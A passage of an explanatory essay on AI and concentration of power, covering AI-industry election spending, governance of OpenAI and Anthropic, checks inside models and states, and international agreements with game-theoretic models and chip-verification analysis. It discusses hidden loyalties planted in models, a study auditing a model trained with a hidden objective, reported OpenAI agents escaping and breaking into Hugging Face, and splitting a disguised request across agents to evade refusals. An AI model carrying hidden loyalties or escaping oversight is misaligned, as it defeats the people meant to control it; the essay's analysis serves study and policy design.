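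Leading the Future's success rate means little because many of its candidates had safe seats. In competitive races, the spending was not very effective. Public First spent $15 million supporting Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, but he lost a primary in which Leading the Future spent $8 million against him. Leading the Future also spent more than $4.1 million on a Republican who lost in South Carolina, a heavily Republican state.

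A few donors supplied much of the money. HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million, and that the two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries and then largely stopped. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) attributes their change of tactics to a backlash from voters of both parties. By election day, two-thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good.

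Elon Musk spent more than $445 million on the elections, nearly four times as much as both networks combined. People have long used wealth to seek political power, and AI fortunes now add to it. Nobody has yet shown that AI money can override what voters want.

### Reasons to doubt the theory

Competition may prevent anyone from getting far enough ahead to dominate. Several companies are close to the frontier, and open-weight models follow within months, which is a good reason to doubt that one company will dominate soon. Competition is less reassuring in the long run. Someone who downloads a model still can't run a million copies of it without enough chips, and a few firms own most of them. Competition could also leave power with five companies instead of one, which would be safer but still not very democratic. And if AI begins to improve itself quickly, rivals a few months behind may be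 unable to catch up.

One reason to doubt that AI will end democracy is that earlier technologies did not, though people feared that some of them would. Hadshar accepts much of this argument, and would expect only a moderate concentration of power, within the historical range, if AI stayed at its late-2025 level. But she argues that earlier machines still needed workers. Kulveit and colleagues add that states extended schooling and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and willing soldiers. If they are right, democracy survived industrialization because industrial states needed their people, which gives little reason to expect it to survive machines that replace them.

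The hardest objection to answer is that most powerful people would lose as well. If a handful of people took control, then senators, generals, judges and most billionaires would all lose power, and they have the means to resist. Hadshar gives several reasons why they might fail:

- Events may move too fast. Courts and legislatures developed at human speed.
- They may not notice. A permanent shift in power can look like ordinary corruption, and companies keep their abilities and private deals secret.
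- War or mass unemployment may distract them.
- Rising share prices may make many of them richer, so that they have less reason to object.

Each person who resists also bears the consequences alone, while everyone shares the benefit. A senator who would like someone to confront a powerful company may not want to be the first to do it.

The Pentagon dispute gives some evidence of how fast courts can act. Anthropic won a temporary order in a month, but Judge Lin's final ruling took six months, enough for time horizons to triple at METR's pace, and the related case was still open in December. Anthropic was able to sue because the government had announced what it was doing, whereas nobody would have a reason to go to court over a hidden loyalty until it was too late.

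Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that theories of gradual decline leave out conflict. They describe many ways AI's effects could reinforce themselves but almost no ways people might resist. He compares new technology to an open door that people can still decline to walk through. The midterms support his view, since hostile voters made a well-funded industry change its plans.

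But people can fight back only while voting and protest still work. Hadshar imagines an America that still holds elections but where nobody has a job. In this scenario, biased AI systems help the parties choose candidates, whoever promises the best handouts wins, and a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment in private. Jedlička's own argument also implies a risk. He points out that a rumour can ruin a healthy bank if enough customers believe it. Similarly, a government that expected a company to become unstoppable might seize it first, and so cause the concentration of power it feared.

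### If progress is slower

Of the theory's five parts, sole access depends most on forecasts that may be wrong. If the machines' abilities doubled every two years instead of every 3.6 months, a four-month lead would make the leader's machines only 1.1 times as capable as its rivals', a gap the rivals could easily tolerate.

The intelligence curse would at least be delayed, because governments will still need people who earn wages and pay taxes until machines can replace most workers. Forecasts by the expert panel described earlier imply about a 40% chance that by 2050 machines will outperform skilled professionals in every mainly mental occupation, and they leave out most physical work. If AI mainly makes workers more productive, the curse may never happen.

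Hidden loyalties would be almost as dangerous if AI progress were slow. They require a model that many institutions use, but it doesn't have to be superintelligent. Slower progress would give testers more time to find them, but it would also leave each compromised model in service for longer.

Rulers could also reduce their need for helpers without any great advance in AI. East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 employees and even more informers to watch some 16 million people. Present models can read and summarize messages, so a modern police state could watch as many people with a much smaller staff. It would still need human police to make arrests, and some of them might refuse.

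The argument about gradual disempowerment does not depend on rapid progress. If disempowerment happened more slowly, the opposition that Jedlička expects would have more time to organize, but the change would also be harder to notice because each year would look much like the last.

Slow progress therefore mainly helps prevent the permanent concentration of power that Stead and Hobbs call extreme. Rivals would have time to catch up, and dictators would grow old and die before machines could keep their regimes going without them. Moderate concentration would still be possible, and the historical range that Hadshar has in mind includes regimes that killed millions of people before they fell.

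## Keeping that power divided and answerable

Regimes that killed millions still depended on people to carry out their orders, and some of those people refused, leaked or fled. If machines do that work, societies will need other checks on power. People have proposed putting them in AI companies, in the machines themselves, in the state and in the economy.

### Inside the company

OpenAI's directors had no duty to make money for shareholders, but they still lacked the power to keep Sam Altman out after they dismissed him in November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The staff who pressed for his return held valuable shares, as TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* points out, and two of the three directors who had fired him resigned. An independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not a dispute over safety, according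 to *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). Dismissal was the only strong measure available to the directors, and using it made everyone at the company choose a side.

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh the public good against its investors' interests. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of it but can appoint and remove every director. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, the foundation's safety committee can also halt a release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Directors who object to one model can now block it without trying to change who runs the company.

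Most of the foundation's directors might have to overrule themselves, though. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a campaign page by critics of the company, reports that nine of the 11 also sit on the company's board. Zico Kolter, one of the other two, chairs the safety committee, which helps. But Altman or someone he designates still makes the first decision on a release, so the committee has to notice any problem that person missed or accepted.

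Anthropic gave power over its board to the five trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, who are outsiders with no financial stake in the company. Under the original plan, described in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the trustees would at first elect one of five directors and eventually three. They now appoint four of seven, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026).

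That majority is weaker than it looks. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* explains that the trust elects three directors by itself, and shareholders elect another three in a vote that the founders control. The trust nominates the seventh, but can't appoint or remove that person without the consent of a committee that the founders will probably control. Reuters' *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic is putting its president, Daniela Amodei, on this committee. She is a founder and the chief executive's sister. In a serious dispute with the founders, the trust can count on only three of the seven votes.

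The trust also cannot dismiss Dario Amodei directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, and would have to elect directors willing to do so. If all seven founders agree, they can dissolve the trust with a majority shareholder vote. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that in a fight over delaying a model, founders and employees could ally against the trustees.

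The trust has some evidence in its favour. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, says that its agreement with the founders helped Anthropic hold back Mythos for several months. But he adds that the founders felt they were ahead of their competitors at the time. The trust has not been tested much, because it has only ever agreed with the people it is supposed to restrain.

### What a stock market listing changes

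Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The founders jointly hold one special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, so public investors cannot outvote them (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*, 2026). New shareholders therefore have little formal power over safety decisions.

They may not need it, because the staff now have the same interest in the share price. NPR puts each founder's stake at more than $20 billion and the holdings of Anthropic's 5,300 employees at an estimated $232 billion, an average of about $44 million each. OpenAI's staff reversed a board decision in 2023, when their whole company was worth about $80 billion.

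Anthropic has also committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, which is roughly 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. It cannot cancel most of its cloud contracts, according to press coverage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. It has about $240 billion in cash and newly raised money, against $70 billion due within a year, so it could afford a long delay today but not an indefinite one, whoever sat on its board.

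Going public made the arrangement easier to see. In early October, loops (2026) could only presume in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that shareholders had some way to dissolve the trust, because its agreement was secret. A month and a half later, NPR could describe how shareholders would do it.

Financial Express' *Sam Altman calls 2026 an ‘ill-advised moment’ for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027* (2026) reports that OpenAI filed confidentially in June to go public, but Altman said in September that 2026 would be an "ill-advised moment". He wanted to deal with safety first. If the company lists in 2027, its share price could fall the same day that foundation directors block a model.

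### Two keys and a record

Boards work too slowly to stop a single person who has access to a powerful model. Researchers often test models without the usual safeguards, and Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* warns that a malicious insider could use such a model for a massive cyberattack. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, who described the danger of hidden loyalties, would therefore let no one person have sole use of the strongest systems.

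A company could require two people to approve each important use of its AI system, and could also record what the system did. American missile crews work under a similar two-person rule, so no officer can launch alone. But the rule does not cover the president, who needs nobody's agreement to order a launch. A company would have the same gap if its engineers needed a second person's approval but its chief executive did not.

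The record is useful only if it is actually kept and goes straight to someone the chief executive cannot dismiss, such as a trustee or an embedded evaluator. The setting that switched off Anthropic's logging for its outside contractors was meant for the company's own staff, whose use of the strongest models most needs a record.

### Inside the machine

If machines refused to help seize power, their refusal would replace some of the resistance that soldiers and officials might have offered. Anthropic publishes *Claude's Constitution*, the rules it trains its model to follow. In a passage that *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* quotes, it wants Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself". The January 2026 version asks Claude to consider whether someone is gaining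 power fairly and openly, and whether courts, elections or the press could still check that power.

Anthropic writes these rules and can change them. Mowshowitz notes in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that the document does not specify who must approve a change. He thinks it is too early to make amendments difficult, since this is at best a second draft and the company will need to correct it. That is reasonable for most of the text, but the passage on power is supposed to bind the people who write the rules. Anthropic could let the trust veto changes to that passage alone, and publish any such changes two months before they take effect.

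Scholars disagree about whether such a machine counts as a check. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) treats some advanced AI systems as a fourth centre of power beside people, the state and companies, and proposes that each of the four restrain the others. An article in Lawfare replies, in effect, that the real power lies with the corporation that builds and configures the model. Both can be right at different times, because a model is independent of its maker only until the maker can retrain it. It may be able to stop a coup planned for tonight, but not one planned for next year, which would leave its maker time to retrain it.

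In their 2025 article *Law-Following AI*, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues worry about "AI henchmen", agents so loyal that they will break the law for whoever operates them. They want developers to build agents that obey at least the most important laws, such as those against murder and violations of constitutional rights, even when the operator orders otherwise. These agents would have legal duties without necessarily having legal rights.

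Having AI follow the law is better than relying on a company's own rules because legislators write the law and judges interpret it, so Dario Amodei's opinion of a military operation would not matter. This approach might even have suited both sides in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, since a law-following Claude would accept all such uses and refuse unlawful ones.

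They would still have argued about who decides what is lawful. Government lawyers can usually produce an opinion that supports what their superiors want. An agent that deferred to them would carry out unlawful orders whenever they had approved them, but if it overruled them whenever it disagreed, it would be taking over the work of a court. The agent could instead refuse orders that are clearly unlawful and wait for a judge to rule on doubtful ones.

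A rule that machines must follow the law offers no protection against a ruler who controls the legislature. Many of the worst acts of twentieth-century governments were legal where they happened. A rule about legitimacy covers some of those cases but is vaguer, and a society might want its machines to follow both rules.

None of these rules helps if someone has trained the machine to hide its loyalties. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded within days. The fourth, which could talk to the model but had no access to its parameters or training data, failed. Outside inspectors looking for hidden loyalties therefore need access to both the parameters and the training data, and they also have to confirm that the model they examined is the one the ministry installs.

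### In the state

Since 2017, German law has allowed an agency to issue a decision entirely by machine only if legislation permits it and the decision involves no discretion. A computer may calculate a tax bill, but a person has to decide whether to forgive it. Limits like this keep some officials in a position to refuse.

Existing limits on force are less well suited to machines. The European Union's AI Act restricts police use of live facial recognition but does not cover military or national security systems. The American Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 stops the president from using the army as a police force unless Congress allows it. That protected people when only an army had enough men to control a city, but a police department with 50,000 armed drones would not need the army's help. Legislators could instead cap the number of armed machines that any one official commands and require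 a named, personally liable officer to approve each use of force against people.

Such limits are expensive and slow governments down, and a country at war will be tempted to drop them. It would be safer to write separate rules for using autonomous weapons at home and abroad, so that an emergency at the border does not automatically allow them on city streets.

Courts and legislatures also need their own AI systems. Congress created the Congressional Budget Office in 1974 partly because members did not want to depend on President Nixon's figures. A parliamentary committee that questioned a ministry's AI with a model two years older would be worse off than Congress was then. The law could give legislatures and courts access to the same systems as the executive, on the same day, and a fixed share of the computing budget. They should also buy from a different supplier where they can, because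 a hidden loyalty in one company's model could otherwise corrupt both the ministry and the people investigating it.

A government can also use its contracts to split work between suppliers, forbid secret changes to a model after delivery, and send usage records to an independent inspector. Commanders who worry that a model might refuse in the middle of an operation could ask for its refusal rules in writing and test them beforehand. But a government that writes its own contract terms can waive them, so the legislature should put the important ones in a statute.

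### In the economy

If only one company sells the best machines, a contract that requires two suppliers is worthless. Antitrust law is supposed to prevent this, but it works slowly. The American government sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020 and did not get a ruling on remedies until September 2025, when the judge declined to make Google sell its browser.

The harder problem for antitrust is that the companies are entangled. Amazon and Google each own stakes in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion, and Anthropic plans to spend about $110 billion on computing from each of them. Both also build competing models. Their shares carry no ordinary votes, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains, but the two companies still have power over Anthropic because they can switch off its computers. Regulators could make it illegal for a cloud company to favour its own models or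 cut off a rival without notice. They would also have to let companies cooperate on safety, because an agreement between competitors to slow development can look very much like a cartel.

Public computing is a cheaper remedy than a break-up. In 2025 the European Union announced €20 billion for up to five large AI computing centres, about a fortieth of what Anthropic has committed to spend, so Europe will not match the leading companies this way. But running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so a modest public system could serve open-weight models to courts, universities and newspapers that might otherwise depend on a company they were investigating.

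In Mint in September 2026, the economist Kaushik Basu argued that a few very rich people could use AI to end democracy, and proposed a special wealth tax whose proceeds would go to people below a certain income. The tax would leave the very rich less to spend on elections. But Anthropic's seven founders would keep their 50.1% and stay in charge even if a tax took all their money, because their special share has no economic value.

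Giving people a share of the income solves a different problem, the loss of wages. Anthropic has pledged at least 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund, which comes to about $7 for each person on Earth at the offer price. Alaska pays its residents more, through a yearly dividend from oil investments that began in 1982. But people who live on a dividend need it to be harder to cut than Alaska's. In 2016 the governor reduced the payment by about half, and the state's highest court upheld his decision.

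In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann suggest giving people property instead, through a single, gradual distribution of tradeable rights to unclaimed resources in space. These rights could become enormously valuable if AI makes the economy grow fast enough. Owners would not have to rely on a government to pay them each year. But poor people might sell their rights early and cheaply, as many Russians did with the privatization vouchers the state gave them in 1992.

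Releasing a model's weights openly is the quickest way to end a company's monopoly on it, but it also lets anyone remove, through further training, any rule against helping a dictator.

### An order to audit the opposition

In September 1972 John Dean, the White House counsel, gave Johnnie Walters, the head of the American tax agency, a list of Nixon's opponents to investigate. Walters took it to the treasury secretary, George Shultz, who told him to do nothing, and Walters locked the list in his safe.

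Suppose AI agents do most of a tax agency's work. Three months before an election, the president orders them to audit the opposition leader and freeze her party's accounts, although she has broken no law.

| Check | When it can act | What it does | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine | Seconds | Refuses, and reports the order | A disguised request, retraining, or another model |
| The state | Days to months | An inspector investigates and a court unfreezes the money | Dismissals, secrecy, or a ruling that the president ignores |
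| The company | Weeks, if it finds out | Refuses to retrain the agents | Government threats, or a copy that it cannot see |
| The economy | Months to years | Independent donors, newspapers and rival suppliers keep the opposition going | Everyone's income depends on the state |

The machine is the first check to act and the only one that can prevent the harm rather than repair it. American law gives it a clear rule to follow. Since 1998, the law has barred the president and his staff from requesting an audit of a particular taxpayer, and any tax employee who receives such a request must report it. But an AI agent is not an employee, so if agents replaced those employees, the duty to report could disappear without anyone repealing it.

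A clever aide who wanted to target the opposition leader's donors would disguise the request. He would ask for audits of everyone who gave more than $1,000 to any of forty charities those donors favour, and divide the work among agents so that each saw only a harmless piece. An inspector could still catch him by counting how many of the party's donors were audited. If they make up 5% of similar taxpayers, about five should turn up in every hundred audits. Forty in a hundred would be almost impossible by chance, and a judge could understand that without following any agent's reasoning.

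If the agents do refuse, the president could order the agency to retrain them, or to download an open-weight model a few months behind the best and modify it so that it doesn't refuse. A law could slow him down by requiring 60 days' public notice before an agency changes its agents' refusal rules. The notice period would take up most of the time before the election.

The inspector comes next, and the president may be able to dismiss her. In January 2025 President Trump fired about 17 inspectors general without giving Congress the notice the law required. In September a judge ruled that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them. In the invented case, a ruling that took eight months would come five months after the vote. A court could issue an emergency order within days, but the opposition leader's lawyers would need to learn about the audit early to seek one. That depends on the record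 reaching someone outside the president's control.

If a government agency runs a model on its own computers, the company that developed it can't see what the agents do. The Pentagon's suspicion that Anthropic had secret access shows how a government would react if the company could see. The company's best chance to intervene comes when the agency asks for help retraining the model. It can then refuse, as Anthropic refused the Pentagon, if it can survive losing the business.

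The economy cannot protect this election, but it determines whether there is still an opposition at the next one. Donors with their own income can pay the opposition party's lawyers and rent. If they all live on a state payment that the same agents administer, the president can put pressure on them by stopping the payment and has no need to audit them.

One action can defeat several checks at once. A president who can replace the inspector, rewrite the agents' rules and cancel the supplier's contract on the same morning faces only one check in practice, even if the table lists several. Checks are separate only if a different person has to give in for each one to fail.

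### How far to spread the machines

Giving strong machines to the opposition, the courts and the press would make the president's plan much harder, but more people who might build a weapon would then have them too. A calculation with invented numbers shows how reducing one danger can increase the other.

Suppose $n$ organisations control the strongest machines. Each year every one of them has a 1% chance of trying to seize power, and each of the others has an even chance of stopping it. Each also has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing some other catastrophe that nobody can stop. The expected number of catastrophes a year is then

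$$R(n) = n\left(\frac{0.01}{2^{\,n-1}} + 0.0001\right).$$

| Organisations | Successful seizures of power per year | Other catastrophes per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0101 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0.0102 |
| 5 | 0.0031 | 0.0005 | 0.0036 |
| 10 | 0.0002 | 0.001 | 0.0012 |
| 100 | Almost none | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | Almost none | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Ten is the safest number of organisations. Two are no safer than one, because the second might also plot to seize power. With a few dozen, a plotter has almost no chance of succeeding, so each additional organisation only adds danger.

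Ball (2026), in *Introducing Intelligence Age*, takes a position of this kind, though without numbers. He says the American founders wanted a "balance of power" in which ambitious people checked one another, rather than power scattered as widely as possible, and he wants the same for AI. Individuals should have broad access to the technology, collective control should cover only a small class of serious risks, and people should be able to trace any high-stakes action by an AI system to someone responsible for it. He would also let people use AI anonymously in many settings, and admits that his principles conflict. Ball works for OpenAI, which would be one of the powers in the balance, so he has an interest in an answer somewhere between one holder of power and a million.

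Supporters of a single project think the second danger is much larger. If each organisation's chance of causing another catastrophe were 1% a year instead of 1 in 10,000, the calculation would give one as the safest number of organisations. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the American government would and should take charge of building superintelligence. He reasoned that it could protect the work from foreign spies better than a start-up, and that nobody would let a private company own nuclear weapons. He trusts courts, elections and the chain of command to restrain the government, as they have for more than two centuries.

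Those restraints depend on people who can refuse, and the project would be building machines to replace those people. Later that year, Hadshar and Davidson concluded that a single Western project would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate so much power. If a government built one anyway, it could at least divide control among several people who do not answer to the same person. A project shared between countries would also give some control to people in other countries, but it would have difficulties of its own.

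Peterson and colleagues are much further from Aschenbrenner's position than Ball is. They regard civilization as already a superintelligence, with no single goal, and would rather strengthen its voluntary cooperation than put any one designed system in charge. In the calculation, making other catastrophes a hundred times rarer raises the safest number only from 10 to 18, far short of everyone. But they reject the calculation's assumption that nobody can stop such a catastrophe. They want far more secure software and a network of automatic monitors that watch one another and reveal information to people only when something crosses a line agreed in advance. Well-defended neighbours would then limit the damage from a malicious one.

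They may be right about what secure software could do. But they concede that engineers have known most of the necessary techniques since the 1960s and 1970s, and that the industry has not adopted them because it would have to rebuild so much. Anyone who releases dangerous models today because of those defences is relying on something that does not exist yet. The calculation is also wrong in the other direction, because it treats the organisations as independent. If ten companies would all give in to the same president, it should count them as one.

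Societies can let many people use the machines without giving as many people control of them. A newspaper can investigate a minister with a rented model whose safeguards still work, and it needs a second supplier more than a copy of the model's parameters. Belshaw's *The concentration of power in AI labs* quotes Alex Chalmers of the Cosmos Institute, who would let professional bodies, universities and open-source communities govern how their own members use AI. The state would handle the few problems that need central control, such as protecting the strongest models from theft. Companies would then have to satisfy many bodies instead of capturing one regulator. Chalmers admits that a handful of laboratories would still make the machines, however many such bodies there were.

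## Making agreements between states

None of these checks binds a foreign government. A country could carefully divide control of its machines and still fall behind a rival that put one general in charge of all its machines. Officials who fear this will resist a slowdown at home unless the rival slows down too.

### Why one country's restraint may fail

Suppose countries A and B are equally advanced, and each must choose between racing to build superintelligence and holding back. In this invented example, the winner of the race scores 10, the loser scores −10, and both score 0 in a tie. Racing also risks losing control of the machines, which would lower both countries' scores by $C$. The chance of that is 10% if one country races and 15% if both do, because competitors take less care. The table gives A's average scores, and B's are the same with the roles reversed.

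| A | B | A's score | If $C = 40$ | If $C = 150$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | $0$ | 0 | 0 |
| Races | Holds back | $10 - 0.1C$ | 6 | −5 |
| Holds back | Races | $-10 - 0.1C$ | −14 | −25 |
| Races | Races | $-0.15C$ | −6 | −22.5 |

When $C$ is 40, A does better by racing whatever B does. B's position is the same, so both race and each scores −6, although each would score 0 if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Both governments race even though they think losing control would be four times as bad as losing the race, because a country that holds back alone is sure to lose the race, while losing control is only a risk.

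*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warns that officials could reason this way and accept a double-digit risk of losing control. It contrasts this with the limit the physicist Arthur Compton set before the first atomic test, which was a three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere.

When $C$ is 150, each country should do whatever the other does. Let $q$ be the chance, in A's view, that B will hold back. Holding back is then better for A if

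$$-25(1-q) > -5q - 22.5(1-q),$$

which is true whenever $q$ is above one third, so A does not need to trust B very much. If $C$ is above 200, A should hold back even when it is certain that B will race. Convincing a government that the danger is real can therefore help an agreement as much as convincing it that the other side is honest.

Inspections can help governments that are less afraid. Suppose $C$ is 40 and both countries have promised to hold back. If A cheats and B notices before A has won, B races too and A scores −6. If B doesn't notice by then, A scores 6. With a chance $d$ that B notices in time, cheating scores $6 - 12d$ on average, which is worse than keeping the promise when $d$ is above one half. Inspectors who caught every cheat a year too late would not help.

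Real agreements also have to deal with third countries. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the leading Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the rules elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years.

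### What states could agree on

| Agreement | What the parties must verify | What a cheat could hide | What happens on a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline and shared information | That reports are true and prompt | Incidents that nobody else noticed | The other side stops sharing |
| Common safety standards | That each regulator runs the agreed tests | Models that a company uses only internally | Other countries refuse its products |
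| Limits on training | Where the chips are and what they are doing | Small sites and more efficient methods | Closer inspection, sanctions, loss of chips |
| Mutual deterrence | Whether a rival is near a decisive lead | Buried sites, or progress that needs few chips | Sabotage, and in the end missiles |
| Treaty against superintelligence | Chips, training runs and research | A small team with a new method | Sanctions, then action to disrupt the project |
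| Joint project | That no member has a second project or a private copy | A stolen model or a hidden loyalty | Expulsion, which achieves little if the member keeps the machines |

### The diplomacy of 2026

So far, governments have tried only the lighter kinds of agreement. In September Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed in Washington to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for incidents. The White House stated that both leaders would use the term "super intelligence", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China's State Council published almost the same sentences but used "AI" instead. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts.

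The Greek technology site InfoCom noted that the announcement did not say when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it or what each side would disclose. If the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had attacked a Chinese bank instead, Beijing would have had to decide quickly whether Washington was responsible. An American official could have used the channel to explain that nobody had ordered the attack, and Beijing would have had more reason to believe this if earlier reports had proved true. The channel would only help if the other side answered. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

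Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC the two had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions made with AI, and that machines should not take major military action on their own. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026), no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement. As a result, nobody has defined "major" or "take part". An officer given four seconds to approve a machine's list of targets would arguably be taking part. By contrast, the White House's published account of a November 2024 meeting between President Biden and Xi recorded that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

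NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that China's account of the Shenzhen talks included a promise of more cooperation on AI, and that both sides vowed to draw up an action plan for their overall relations. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* notes that this account did not mention AI chips, although they were among the most closely watched issues.

Chinese officials regularly call for human control of AI. Xi said in Washington that China and the United States had "the capability and responsibility" to ensure it, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). In November, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, went further in *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), which warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an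 intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. If China's leaders believe this, their $C$ is high, though the essay doesn't commit them to anything.

They also want access to the technology. China's Global AI Governance Initiative, which its foreign ministry published in October 2023, opposes technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. China is therefore unlikely to treat safety and American chip controls as separate subjects.

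Other governments have made broader appeals. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories promised shared alerts about serious incidents, and outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, cannot compel countries to act, but two weeks later he called on them to develop a global framework with independent oversight within a year, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026).

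Countries could give common standards more force by tying them to trade. The American aviation regulator assesses how well other governments supervise their airlines, and airlines from a country that fails cannot add routes to the United States. Mexico failed in 2021 and regained its rating in 2023, after improving its oversight. A similar rule for AI would give companies that want foreign customers a reason to comply, but it would not cover a model that a company or an army kept for its own use.

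### Counting chips

A limit on training works only if inspectors can find the computers. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide this job into watching known sites, tracking new chips and finding hidden stocks of existing chips.

They expect the first two to be feasible. Inspectors could work permanently at each data centre, as they do at American nuclear plants, and cut the power if they could not tell what the chips were doing. New chips depend on very few companies. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, only three companies make the necessary memory, and TSMC makes nearly all the most advanced processors.

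Existing chips are harder to track. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, but it has identified the buildings that house only 15% of the total. Its search for those buildings was limited to large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think more work could reduce the number of chips without a known owner to about a million.

Small sites are also hard to see. The table gives their size in H100s, which are widely used Nvidia chips. Its last column assumes that better methods keep reducing the computing power needed for a given ability, each year to a third of what it was the year before.

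| H100s | Power | What an observer would see | When it could match 10,000 H100s today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling equipment far too large for the building | Now |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled units like those on a hospital or supermarket | In about 2 years |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container | In about 4 years |

In one test with satellite pictures, a computer program recognized every data centre above 10 megawatts but none below. A state might be able to hide even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100 chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore recommends tracking chips instead of looking for secret data centres. It also warns that very capable AI might defeat the monitoring equipment.

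*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes, more hopefully, that with serious effort states could verify compliance with rules for AI in data centres within a few years, even on pessimistic assumptions. Both conclusions may be right, since monitoring a data centre at a known location is much easier than finding a hidden one. Inspectors may become able to monitor known data centres at the same time as hidden sites become too small to find.

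### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think states already restrain one another without a treaty. If one state seemed close to superintelligence, its rivals would fear that it might either succeed or lose control of the machine, so they would sabotage the project. They would first spy on it, then secretly corrupt the training, then openly attack the power or cooling, and as a last resort bomb the data centre. The three call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

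The arrangement would still need some agreements. Under the proposal, states would explain in advance what would provoke each step, build data centres far from cities, and accept inspections so that rivals could tell a dangerous training run from an ordinary chatbot service. They would also promise not to fortify their data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972 so that each stayed vulnerable.

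*Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that if projects became hard to hack or sabotage, missiles would be the only threat left, which would be dangerously unstable. The trigger is also vague. A missile launch is easy to recognise, but METR needed eleven weeks inside Anthropic to judge how much AI had sped up its research.

Since METR published its answer in November, nobody has reported an attack on Anthropic's data centres. Rivals may not have been alarmed, they may have acted secretly, or the deterrent may be weaker than its proponents believe. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right, so the deterrent is hard to rely on.

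### A treaty against superintelligence

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a treaty that could halt progress for decades. It would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ operations, a limit some 2025 models already exceed, and require approval for any above $10^{22}$. Anyone with more than 16 H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep them at a monitored site.

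An H100 can perform about $10^{15}$ operations a second. If $n$ of them work at 40% of full speed, a run of $F$ operations takes

$$t = \frac{F}{0.4 \times 10^{15} \times n} \text{ seconds.}$$

A forbidden training run would take about five years on sixteen chips, but only three days at a hidden site with 10,000. Because better methods would soon make smaller sites dangerous, the treaty would also ban research into more efficient training. Inspectors would interview researchers, and member states would offer asylum to whistleblowers. The top AI companies employ only an estimated 5,000 technical staff, few enough to keep track of.

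A country that suspected another of breaking the agreement could demand an explanation within five days. It could then request an inspection, and the suspected country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the order. Even if everyone acted promptly, this would take about a week, and a secret project might need no longer than that if Forethought is right that chips would pile up during a slowdown.

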